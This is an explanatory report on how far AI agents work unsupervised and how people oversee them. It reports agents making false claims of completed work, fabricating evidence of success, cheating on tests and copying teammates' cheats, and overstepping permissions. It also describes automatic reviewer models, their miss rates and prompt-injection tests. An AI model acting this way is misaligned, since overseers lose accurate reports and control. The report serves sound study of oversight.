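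In the failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. Half the runs could no longer be saved by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. Zhao and colleagues also had a second model monitor the runs and judge whether each could still be saved. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the runs that couldn't, far below the 90% in the example above, and it seldom flagged them in time.

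### Wrong assumptions and lost rules

The most common cause of a decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption by the agent. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when a version-control command failed because there was no repository there. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

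An agent can also start with the right instructions and lose them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first compaction summary and about two from the tenth, even though the harness explicitly prompted agents for constraints to keep. Each later summary starts from the previous one, so a dropped rule does not return. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

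This barely showed in test scores. More frequent compaction didn't measurably change the scores of two of the models, because the agent could reread its own files to see what it had built. But code files don't record what the user told the agent to leave alone. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch. In a migration, for example, a summary would probably keep "use the new version everywhere" but might drop "leave the payments module as it is".

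Keeping the original request in the prompt at all times protects the rules in it, but not instructions that the user adds later. Lost rules also don't explain all rule-breaking, since the agents that cheated in Salle and colleagues' runs started doing so before the first compaction.

### Stopping early and claiming success

Some agents do less than the user asked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, such as a company's billing code or a collection of mathematical proofs. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a single line from a file counted as opening it. All the files fitted into the context window, so compaction was not the cause.

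An agent may have good reason to search selectively, but it should say so. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5, one of the better performers, opened every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 39. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Telling agents to use subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

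False reports also turn up in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real developer sessions with the logs behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, a database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

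A report on finished work can still contain a false claim, so the 37% is not a failure rate. But among 339 claims that agents took back when users challenged them, 69% had overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem. Software can do some of this checking because the log usually records what actually happened. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-line request to look for false claims.

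Zhao and colleagues found that agents had fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs they studied, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer be saved. The timing suggests that fabrication was mostly a response to failure and seldom its cause. A success report at the end of a long, troubled run therefore deserves more suspicion than one from a run that went smoothly.

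### Passing the tests with broken work

An agent's work can be poor even if its report is honest and the work passes every test. In March, METR (2026) published a study of changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. Maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Four developers reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder. Many of the rejected changes did not fix the underlying problem, so the objections were not only about style.

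The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, but the result does show how far a test suite can fall short as a checker. Chen and colleagues also cite studies that trace a substantial share of successes on this family of benchmarks to weak tests or to solutions the models had seen in training.

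All this supports part of an argument by Jason Gorman, who trains software developers. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that many people who report long unattended successes have not noticed the failures. The agent fails at one step, declares success and builds the next step on the error. Gorman recommends mutation testing, in which developers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Gorman says this usually reveals that the code is probably broken without anyone realising.

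Gorman's main examples are a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long experiments. (A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run.) Gorman writes that they "didn't work", but this is wrong for the compiler. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux, a very large program, for three types of processor. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

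The compiler has defects, but they did not go unnoticed. On one of the three processor types it relies on an existing compiler for part of the start-up code, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Carlini knew what the compiler could do because building Linux is a demanding test that does not depend on the agents' own reports.

Gorman also maintains that nobody has shown *reliable* autonomy over long tasks. One compiler cannot refute that, because reliability is a success rate over many attempts. Gorman's suggestion that this kind of technology may never be reliable has less support, since the newest models' error rates in Hamilton's fits were orders of magnitude lower than those of the oldest. Gorman's warning applies best where the only evidence of success is the agent's report or a limited set of tests, which is fairly common.

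### Cheating on the checks

Long runs depend on checkers to expose errors so they can be repaired. Reward hacking makes a checker less useful, because an agent that exploits the checker produces wrong work that passes.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR usually treats such attempts as failures, which gave the model a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Treating them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because this left several of the most informative long tasks without data.

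METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings. Even so, the way evaluators score cheating can change an estimate more than twentyfold, which readers cannot tell from one figure alone.

Cheating can also spread from agent to agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94%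 cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The formula pⁿ assumes that one step's failure does not affect the next. Here one accepted failure made the next one almost certain.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

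The habit also carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so a new context window removed most of the effect. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of the work was labelled. With one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

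Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and results differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models may not do better in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also short and impossible to complete honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is unknown how often cheats arise and spread in a company's real codebase. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

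## What replaces approval of every step

People approve almost every action an agent proposes, even though the approval step is meant to catch errors before they do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most commands are routine and should be approved. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

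The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because it was just as artificial at the fifth prompt as at the sixtieth.

Many users also bypass the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users have written standing rules for shell commands, many of which are broad enough to permit nearly anything. So the alternatives to step-by-step approval mostly replace inattentive approval or no approval at all. Each alternative hides part of the work from the user, and most products combine several.

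### Permitted actions and isolated workspaces

An allowed-action list names what the agent may do without asking. In Claude Code, the built-in list covers actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can add their own rules. Listed actions run without the user seeing them, whatever the circumstances. For example, a rule that lets the agent run the test suite may be harmless at first but become dangerous if somebody later connects the tests to a live database.

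An isolated workspace, or sandbox, restricts what the agent can reach, for example to one project folder with no internet access. The agent asks for approval only when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others. In an example OpenAI drew from its own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

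A sandbox protects what is outside it but doesn't ensure that the work inside it is good. During a migration, an agent can rewrite the payments module it was told to leave alone, or mark failing tests to be skipped, without reaching the sandbox's boundary. The boundary can also fail. Most of Anthropic's engineering effort to limit damage has gone into such barriers, and many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

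### Approving a plan

Some agents write a plan before they act, and the person approves it or sends it back. A plan is short enough to read, and the person sees it while changing course is still easy. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people read plans more closely. But plans also leave more room for disagreement, and users may reject one because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

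After approving the plan, the person no longer sees the steps or any departure from it. The person also hasn't approved choices that the plan never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Codex had to choose the best setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups. The plan listed two measures, accuracy and recall (the share of real cases the program finds), but didn't specify which mattered more. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and found every real case. The other had an accuracy of 0.80 and found a third of them. Codex chose the second and mentioned its assumption only in the final report.

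### A second model as reviewer

In automatic review, another model decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Claude Code has used this arrangement by default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, so it no longer asks those users about each action unless they choose that setting. It works as follows:

1. Actions on the allowed list and edits inside the project folder go ahead. Version control lets the user inspect and reverse those edits later.
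2. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the reviewer considers the same information again at greater length. This clears most false alarms.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the person. An unattended run ends.

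The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Codex. That system reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor's tool checks actions against an allowed list, then tries a sandbox, and sends the remaining actions to its reviewer.

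The developers have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first published tests | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Not given | 11% of the commands shown to the testers; 7% of artificial attacks, down from 12% before improvements |
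| Codex, April 2026 | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of artificial cases of overstepping |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions, rightly or wrongly | Not given |

The rates are not comparable, because each developer chose its own test cases. The 17% is the most realistic figure, since it comes from actions agents really attempted at Anthropic, but it rests on nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

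A reviewer's misses accumulate over a long run, as other errors do. If an agent oversteps ten times and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each overstep, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%. With a 7% miss rate, it is still 52%.

Even so, the reviewer did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it let through. The remaining 110 got past both. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work.

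The same caution applies to a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review lowered the success rate from 19% to 6%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

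With automatic review, the person sees only the few decisions that the agent and the reviewer model fail to resolve. In OpenAI's example, 720 of the 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which approved 713. In four of the remaining seven cases the agent found another way, and the other three reached the user. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that about 7% of chats in Cursor's tool lead to at least one interruption.

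Trębacz and colleagues warn that this kind of review comes with no guarantees and cannot be relied on against a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Questions, interruptions and the final review

An agent can also stop on its own. In a sample of turns from Anthropic's February study, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for missing access (12%). These stops don't catch mistakes that the agent doesn't suspect, such as when GPT-5 built its website in the wrong folder because it assumed it was in the right one.

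Users can stop some of those mistakes by interrupting the agent, but only while they are watching, so this does not help during an unattended overnight run. Even a user who is watching cannot react in time to stop an email that the agent sends in a second. People also interrupt for reasons besides errors. About 32% of interruptions in the same study supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

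The person can review the finished work at the end. The reviewer sees the changed files, the test results and the agent's summary, but usually not the abandoned attempts or what the agent did outside the code. This review takes time and comes too late to stop anything that has already left the workspace. Osmani warns against "summary substitution", in which people read the agent's account instead of the evidence. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in over a third of such accounts, which makes relying on them risky.

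Models can help with this review too. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code than when it received only the changed lines.

### How much independence people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, shows how people used many of these arrangements before automatic review became the default. It uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only single tool calls there. The paper also uses data from Claude Code, a single product that people use mostly for programming, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Claude itself judged how complex or risky the work was and whether a person was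 involved.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic's staff checked the classifications and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat these estimates as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

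About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher, because a coding job with hundreds of file edits adds far more calls to the total than a job in which an agent looks up an address and sends one message.

The median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat from mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

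Experienced users auto-approved and interrupted more often than new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift to active monitoring. But both rates are averages over users with similar experience, so they don't show that the same people who auto-approve also monitor.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

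Anthropic's June study of 400,000 sessions did not repeat these measurements, but it found that a prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to about five actions, while an expert's prompt led to twelve. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the execution. How long an agent works alone therefore depends on the user as well as the model.

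### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic infers from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly in length. If users were letting the same model run for longer from week to week, they had not been using all of its ability before. But these turns are only one in a thousand, and turn length is a rough proxy for independence, because a faster model or several subagents can shorten a turn without any more supervision. Turn length also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

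The figures from Anthropic's staff include success, as judged by Claude, and show that fewer interventions went together with better results. The same pattern would appear if the models had improved and users had loosened their supervision at the same pace, which would leave no unused ability.

Anthropic also points to METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate measures human time rather than runtime, and it is for a 50% success rate, which few people would accept for important work. If the error rate is constant, as in Ord's first model, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. Users who give such an agent only short tasks may do so because they want reliable results.

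How much freedom an agent gets should also depend on more than its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever its capability. A hospital may have good reasons to restrict an agent that a hobbyist would leave running all night, and it isn't useful to call that difference in autonomy an overhang.

All of this data comes from one company, Anthropic. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis from spring 2026, offers an outside check, although it also covers only Claude Code. It uses activity records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software that measures engineering teams. The median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Many short turns and a few very long ones therefore appear outside Anthropic's data too. The 94-minute figure may not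 continue Anthropic's trend, because the users differ and Jellyfish counted turns in whole minutes, including time when the agent was idle.

That idle time can be considerable. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent took over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Neither needed much of the kind of independence that matters for an overhang.

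Jellyfish also found that human involvement was low in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of the turns below the 90th percentile. Part of the difference is due to turn length, since two minutes of typing is most of a three-minute turn but only about 2% of a ninety-minute one.

Opus 4.7's longest turns exceeded 150 minutes soon after release but settled near 90 minutes, within Opus 4.6's range of 70 to 100. The early rise looks more like a burst of experimentation than a lasting increase, although Jellyfish credits Opus 4.7 with longer runs than Opus 4.6.

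Some users in late 2025 could probably have let their agents run longer. Finding out how many, and on which tasks, would require an experiment that gives agents comparable work with more and less supervision, then compares the accepted results and the damage.

### Which decisions deserve a check

If a person will look at only a few of an agent's decisions, something has to select the ones that need attention. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench, a test of how well models do this for programming work. By their standard, the user must hear about a decision if it breaks an explicit instruction, changes what the task or its evidence means, risks substantial rework or would probably change the user's mind. Choices that are easier to revise but affect, for example, cost or compatibility are worth mentioning but less urgent.

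The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from documents that describe existing programs. The monitoring model has to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each program so that all existing tests still passed. One such change might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match.
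- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model receives the record up to that point and has to name the decision at issue, such as a clean-up that would delete data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with the evidence in a more organised form. For the sessions, an ordinary program grouped each request with the actions that followed and the agent's reply, and kept references to the original record. For code, it linked each result to the conditions and operations behind it. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range across the eight models:

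| Task | Raw material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify missing requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Locate changed behaviour (SilentSwap) | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Name the decision the user objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence (FeedbackTrace) | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Organising the evidence helped models find the relevant place in the record more than it helped them understand what was at stake. It helped with long records, where relevant facts are easy to miss. With raw records, three of the models cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by 11 points. Removing the grouping of requests, actions and replies lowered the share of sessions with correct evidence by 4 to 12 points.

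The main obstacle, though, was identifying which decision mattered, rather than finding the evidence. The researchers traced the failures of those three models and found that, in FeedbackTrace, the relevant events were in the model's input every time, so a more complete log would not have helped.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision that the user should check. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those sessions and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, which is hardly better than flagging everything. If one session in ten needed a check, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts per hundred sessions, and about 14 of them would be false. Users might soon dismiss the alerts as they do permission prompts.

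The models ran with reasoning off or set to low, so they could probably do better with more reasoning, though that would cost more. The FeedbackTrace benchmark may also be too easy, because it contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to find.

Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and tested it on five research tasks adapted from documented failures, running each task once with the added review and once without. The review exposed the problem in all five. Five single runs on known problems cannot show how often the method would work elsewhere, but they show what kind of evidence a person needs. In one task, Codex alone recommended a model that scored 75% against a baseline of 72%. With the review, it traced the extra training data and found that 8 of the 80 new samples came from the data used for scoring. In another,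 Codex alone reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks. The review showed that the program had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service.

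## What assistants on sale already do with little supervision

As of December 2026, a person with a paid subscription can have an agent attempt a bug fix overnight, research a market or reconcile a set of accounts. Vendors sell many of the tools described so far in one package, with the sandbox, automatic reviewer and scheduler already set up. Their help pages describe these products better than their advertising does, because customers need to know when a run will stop and what the agent cannot access.

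### Four levels of availability

Any customer on the right plan can use a product on general sale. Customers can also use a feature in limited preview, but the vendor may still change or withdraw it. Some systems run only inside the company that built them, and others have only been announced.

A product can be widely available while it is still labelled a "preview". Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks, which start the agent at a set time or after an event, are a "research preview", but Anthropic includes them in five paid plans. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office jobs, is on general sale but can be hard to get at work. At California State University, Chico, people have to request access, and Chico State's *ChatGPT Work* explains that the university cannot raise their usage limits.

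OpenAI labels some Codex features by maturity: "under development", "experimental", "beta" or "stable". Its *Codex Manual* recommends only stable features for production use. Goal mode, in which Codex works towards an objective until it meets stated criteria, was experimental until May 2026. It then went on general release, according to the newsletter writer Kosuke, who cites OpenAI's claim that it can work for hours or even days. The claim does not cover how often Codex reaches the goal.

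Several of the most striking feats of 2026 came from models that their developers had not released, so customers could not have used these models for the same work. Companies that don't sell AI models also build agents for their own use. The chipmaker AMD, for example, runs internal multi-agent systems alongside Codex and Claude Code, according to Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. Cursor's agents already repair failed checks automatically for team accounts, and the company promises the same to other customers "soon" in *Capabilities*.

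The table shows what vendors documented between June and November 2026.

| Product | Availability | The customer supplies | The customer gets back | Some documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, scheduled in the cloud | Preview, on paid plans | A prompt, repositories, connected services, a trigger | A session record, often with a pull request | Scheduled runs at most once an hour |
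| Codex | General sale | A goal, relevant files, constraints, a definition of "done" | Changed code and a report | A usage allowance; a sandbox by default |
| Cursor cloud agents | General sale | A prompt, usually with a repository | A pull request with screenshots or video | Ten automatic repairs per pull request; waits of up to 180 days |
| ChatGPT Work | General sale | An outcome, files, connected apps | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | A usage allowance; some actions wait for approval |
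| Claude Cowork | General sale | An outcome and chosen files | Finished files | A usage allowance; permanent deletion needs permission |
| Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT | General sale | An instruction and a time or event | A notification, report or updated document | 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on the plan |
| Cursor Automations | General sale | A prompt, a trigger, a choice of tools | Comments, messages or pull requests | No code changes unless the user selects a repository |

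### Software: a ticket for a contractor

In the first example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the agent takes the top bug from the team's list at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. The developer writes the prompt once and chooses the repositories, the outside services and the level of internet access. For each run, Claude Code copies the repository to one of Anthropic's servers, makes changes on a separate branch and runs whatever commands it needs.

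These runs normally use automatic review. If the reviewer blocks the agent too often, the run stops and waits for a person, possibly until the morning. The developer cannot avoid this by writing a blanket approval into the prompt. Anthropic treats a stored prompt as an assignment but not as consent to a particular action, because nobody is there when the run starts.

In the morning, the developer finds a draft pull request, or a run that ended without one. The list of past runs doesn't reliably show whether the agent did the job. Anthropic marks a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent couldn't reach a website it needed or left the bug unfixed. Those problems appear only in the transcript. Any commits carry the developer's name, so colleagues may not realise that an agent made them.

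The Codex manual recommends that a request, like a ticket for an outside contractor, state the goal, the relevant files, the constraints and what must be true when the work is finished. In the cloud version, as OpenAI's *Cloud environments* described it in April, Codex returned an answer and a list of changed lines, and the user decided whether to open a pull request. On the user's own computer, Codex works in a sandbox without internet access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

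The manual also says that Codex handles complex work better when the user breaks it into smaller steps. That advice is hard to reconcile with a mode that runs for days, unless the job has a clear end point. Osmani recommends goals that software can measure, such as getting a web page ready to use in under a second, and warns against vague ones such as "improving user experience in general".

Cursor gives each cloud agent its own virtual machine with a full desktop. The agent can start the program it has changed, click through it and attach a video to the pull request. The video is better evidence than the agent's summary, although it shows only what the agent recorded. The developer can also take over the desktop and try the program before accepting the changes.

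After opening a pull request, the agent can pause and resume when a reviewer comments or an automatic check fails. It ignores checks that were already failing before its change, and it stops making automatic repairs once a person adds a commit or sends it a message. It makes at most ten repairs per pull request. Since August, Cursor has also let users set a long-lived goal, such as fixing all the tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. Long runs can become expensive because Cursor charges for cloud agents by usage. According to an April reply in the company's forum thread *What is the pricing structure for using Cloud Agents?*, customers have to set a spending limit before they start their first cloud agent.

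By May, cloud agents were producing more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally, according to *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), Anthropic's listing for a talk by two Cursor engineers. Pull requests vary widely in size, so this figure doesn't measure the agents' share of the work. Google has a similar product, Jules, which left public testing in August 2025.

Asana, which makes project-management software, used Codex for a migration much like the one in this report's running example. Its user-interface tests depended on Enzyme, a testing library that was no longer maintained and was blocking other upgrades. Asana had estimated that rewriting the tests for the replacement library would take at least five years and cost about $6 million. Moore, drawing on an account that OpenAI published, reports that up to four agents finished the work in two weeks for about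 $12,000. The agents worked in separate copies of the code from a five-sentence prompt, which had produced better results than a more structured set-up. One engineer checked on them twice a day and reviewed every change before it was merged.

The comparison favors the agents, because the $6 million is only an estimate for work that nobody did by hand. But the saving would be large even if the estimate were ten times too high. The engineer's review mattered more here than in most migrations. Tests usually show whether a migration has broken something, but here the agents were rewriting the tests, and a weakened test would still have passed.

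A script could not have done the job because each test needed rewriting in its own way. Anthropic suggests a similar use of its scheduled tasks for a company that maintains the same library in two programming languages. Whenever somebody merges a change to one version, the agent writes the equivalent change for the other and opens a pull request. Neither a script nor a scheduler can do that translation unless somebody has written a rule for every case. A contractor could do it, but few companies would hire one for each small change.

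### Research reports and office work

To get a research report from ChatGPT Work, a customer describes the desired result and adds any files, constraints and criteria for judging it. The agent breaks the job into steps, searches the web and the customer's connected apps, compares sources and writes the document. While the agent works, the customer can follow its progress, answer questions or change its direction. OpenAI introduced the product in July and claimed in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that it can keep working on a project for hours. OpenAI separately updated GPT-6 Pro, a model for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, adding agents that work on different parts of a task in parallel. The user can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

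Before research agents, the closest equivalent was briefing a junior analyst. Saved searches and news alerts collected new material automatically, but they always ran the same query. An agent can choose its next search based on what it has just read. The customer has nothing like a test suite for checking the resulting report, and Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have read files they had never opened, so anyone relying on the report has reason to check some of its sources. Microsoft has offered a comparable agent, Researcher, in Microsoft 365 Copilot since 2025.

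OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work helps its own finance staff with forecasting and the month-end close, when they establish what the company earned and spent that month. It helps them find the source data, move it into a spreadsheet, reconcile it, prepare slides and verify the results. OpenAI says this cut the close and forecasting from days to hours, and the staff now spend more of their time explaining why the forecast changed.

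Accountants have automated parts of this work for decades with spreadsheet macros and, later, workflow tools that copy data from one program to another. A macro typically breaks when somebody renames a column. An agent can recognize that "Net revenue" in one file and "Revenue after returns" in another mean the same thing. It can also wrongly match columns that mean different things without producing an error message, so the accountant still has to check the totals against figures the agent did not produce.

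Anthropic sells a similar product, Claude Cowork. The user describes an outcome and comes back to finished files, and Anthropic runs the work in the cloud. It costs $20 per person per month for teams of 2 to 150, with usage limits (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork*). The agent has to ask before it permanently deletes a file. For other actions, users can choose automatic review. According to Anthropic, this review skips tools from connected services that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the service marks the tool as destructive. A user who chose that setting for an email tool to save clicks may therefore have removed the only check on what the agent sends.

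In July, OpenAI counted more than 5 million people using Codex every week, and more than 1 million using it for work other than software development. The quality of that work is harder to judge because most published cases come from the vendors and their customers. Angela Ferrante, a marketing manager at Zapier, used ChatGPT Work to build a system that reviews thousands of sales leads a month and shows where nobody followed up. The system found "seven figures in potential sales", which doesn't measure how much was actually sold.

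In another of OpenAI's cases, the company's sales staff produced a trial version of a product for a customer within 24 hours instead of several weeks. The agent organised the notes from the first conversation, passed the request to a specialist and worked with the technical team. People evidently did part of the job, so the case doesn't show how much time the agent saved. It may have helped most by getting the request to the right person on the same day.

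### Browsers and whole computers

When a program has no connection that an agent can use directly, the agent can work from screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, which the industry calls computer use. Anthropic first released this ability in October 2024 and added it to Cowork and Claude Code in March 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI counters Anthropic with major Codex update*. OpenAI added it to Codex a month later, according to its *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026).

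One of OpenAI's examples is a morning check of several websites and dashboards. The customer lists the pages once and describes what to look for. Each morning the agent opens them, compares them with what it found before and sends a report summarising the changes. On a desktop computer it can also click and type in the customer's own programs in the background. It stops if it needs approval, for example before it sends a message or changes data in somebody else's system.

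Companies have long used robotic process automation for such chores. That software replays recorded or programmed clicks and often fails when a button moves. An agent can look for the button in its new place or close an unexpected pop-up window. This flexibility also makes mistakes harder to predict, because the agent may choose the wrong button.

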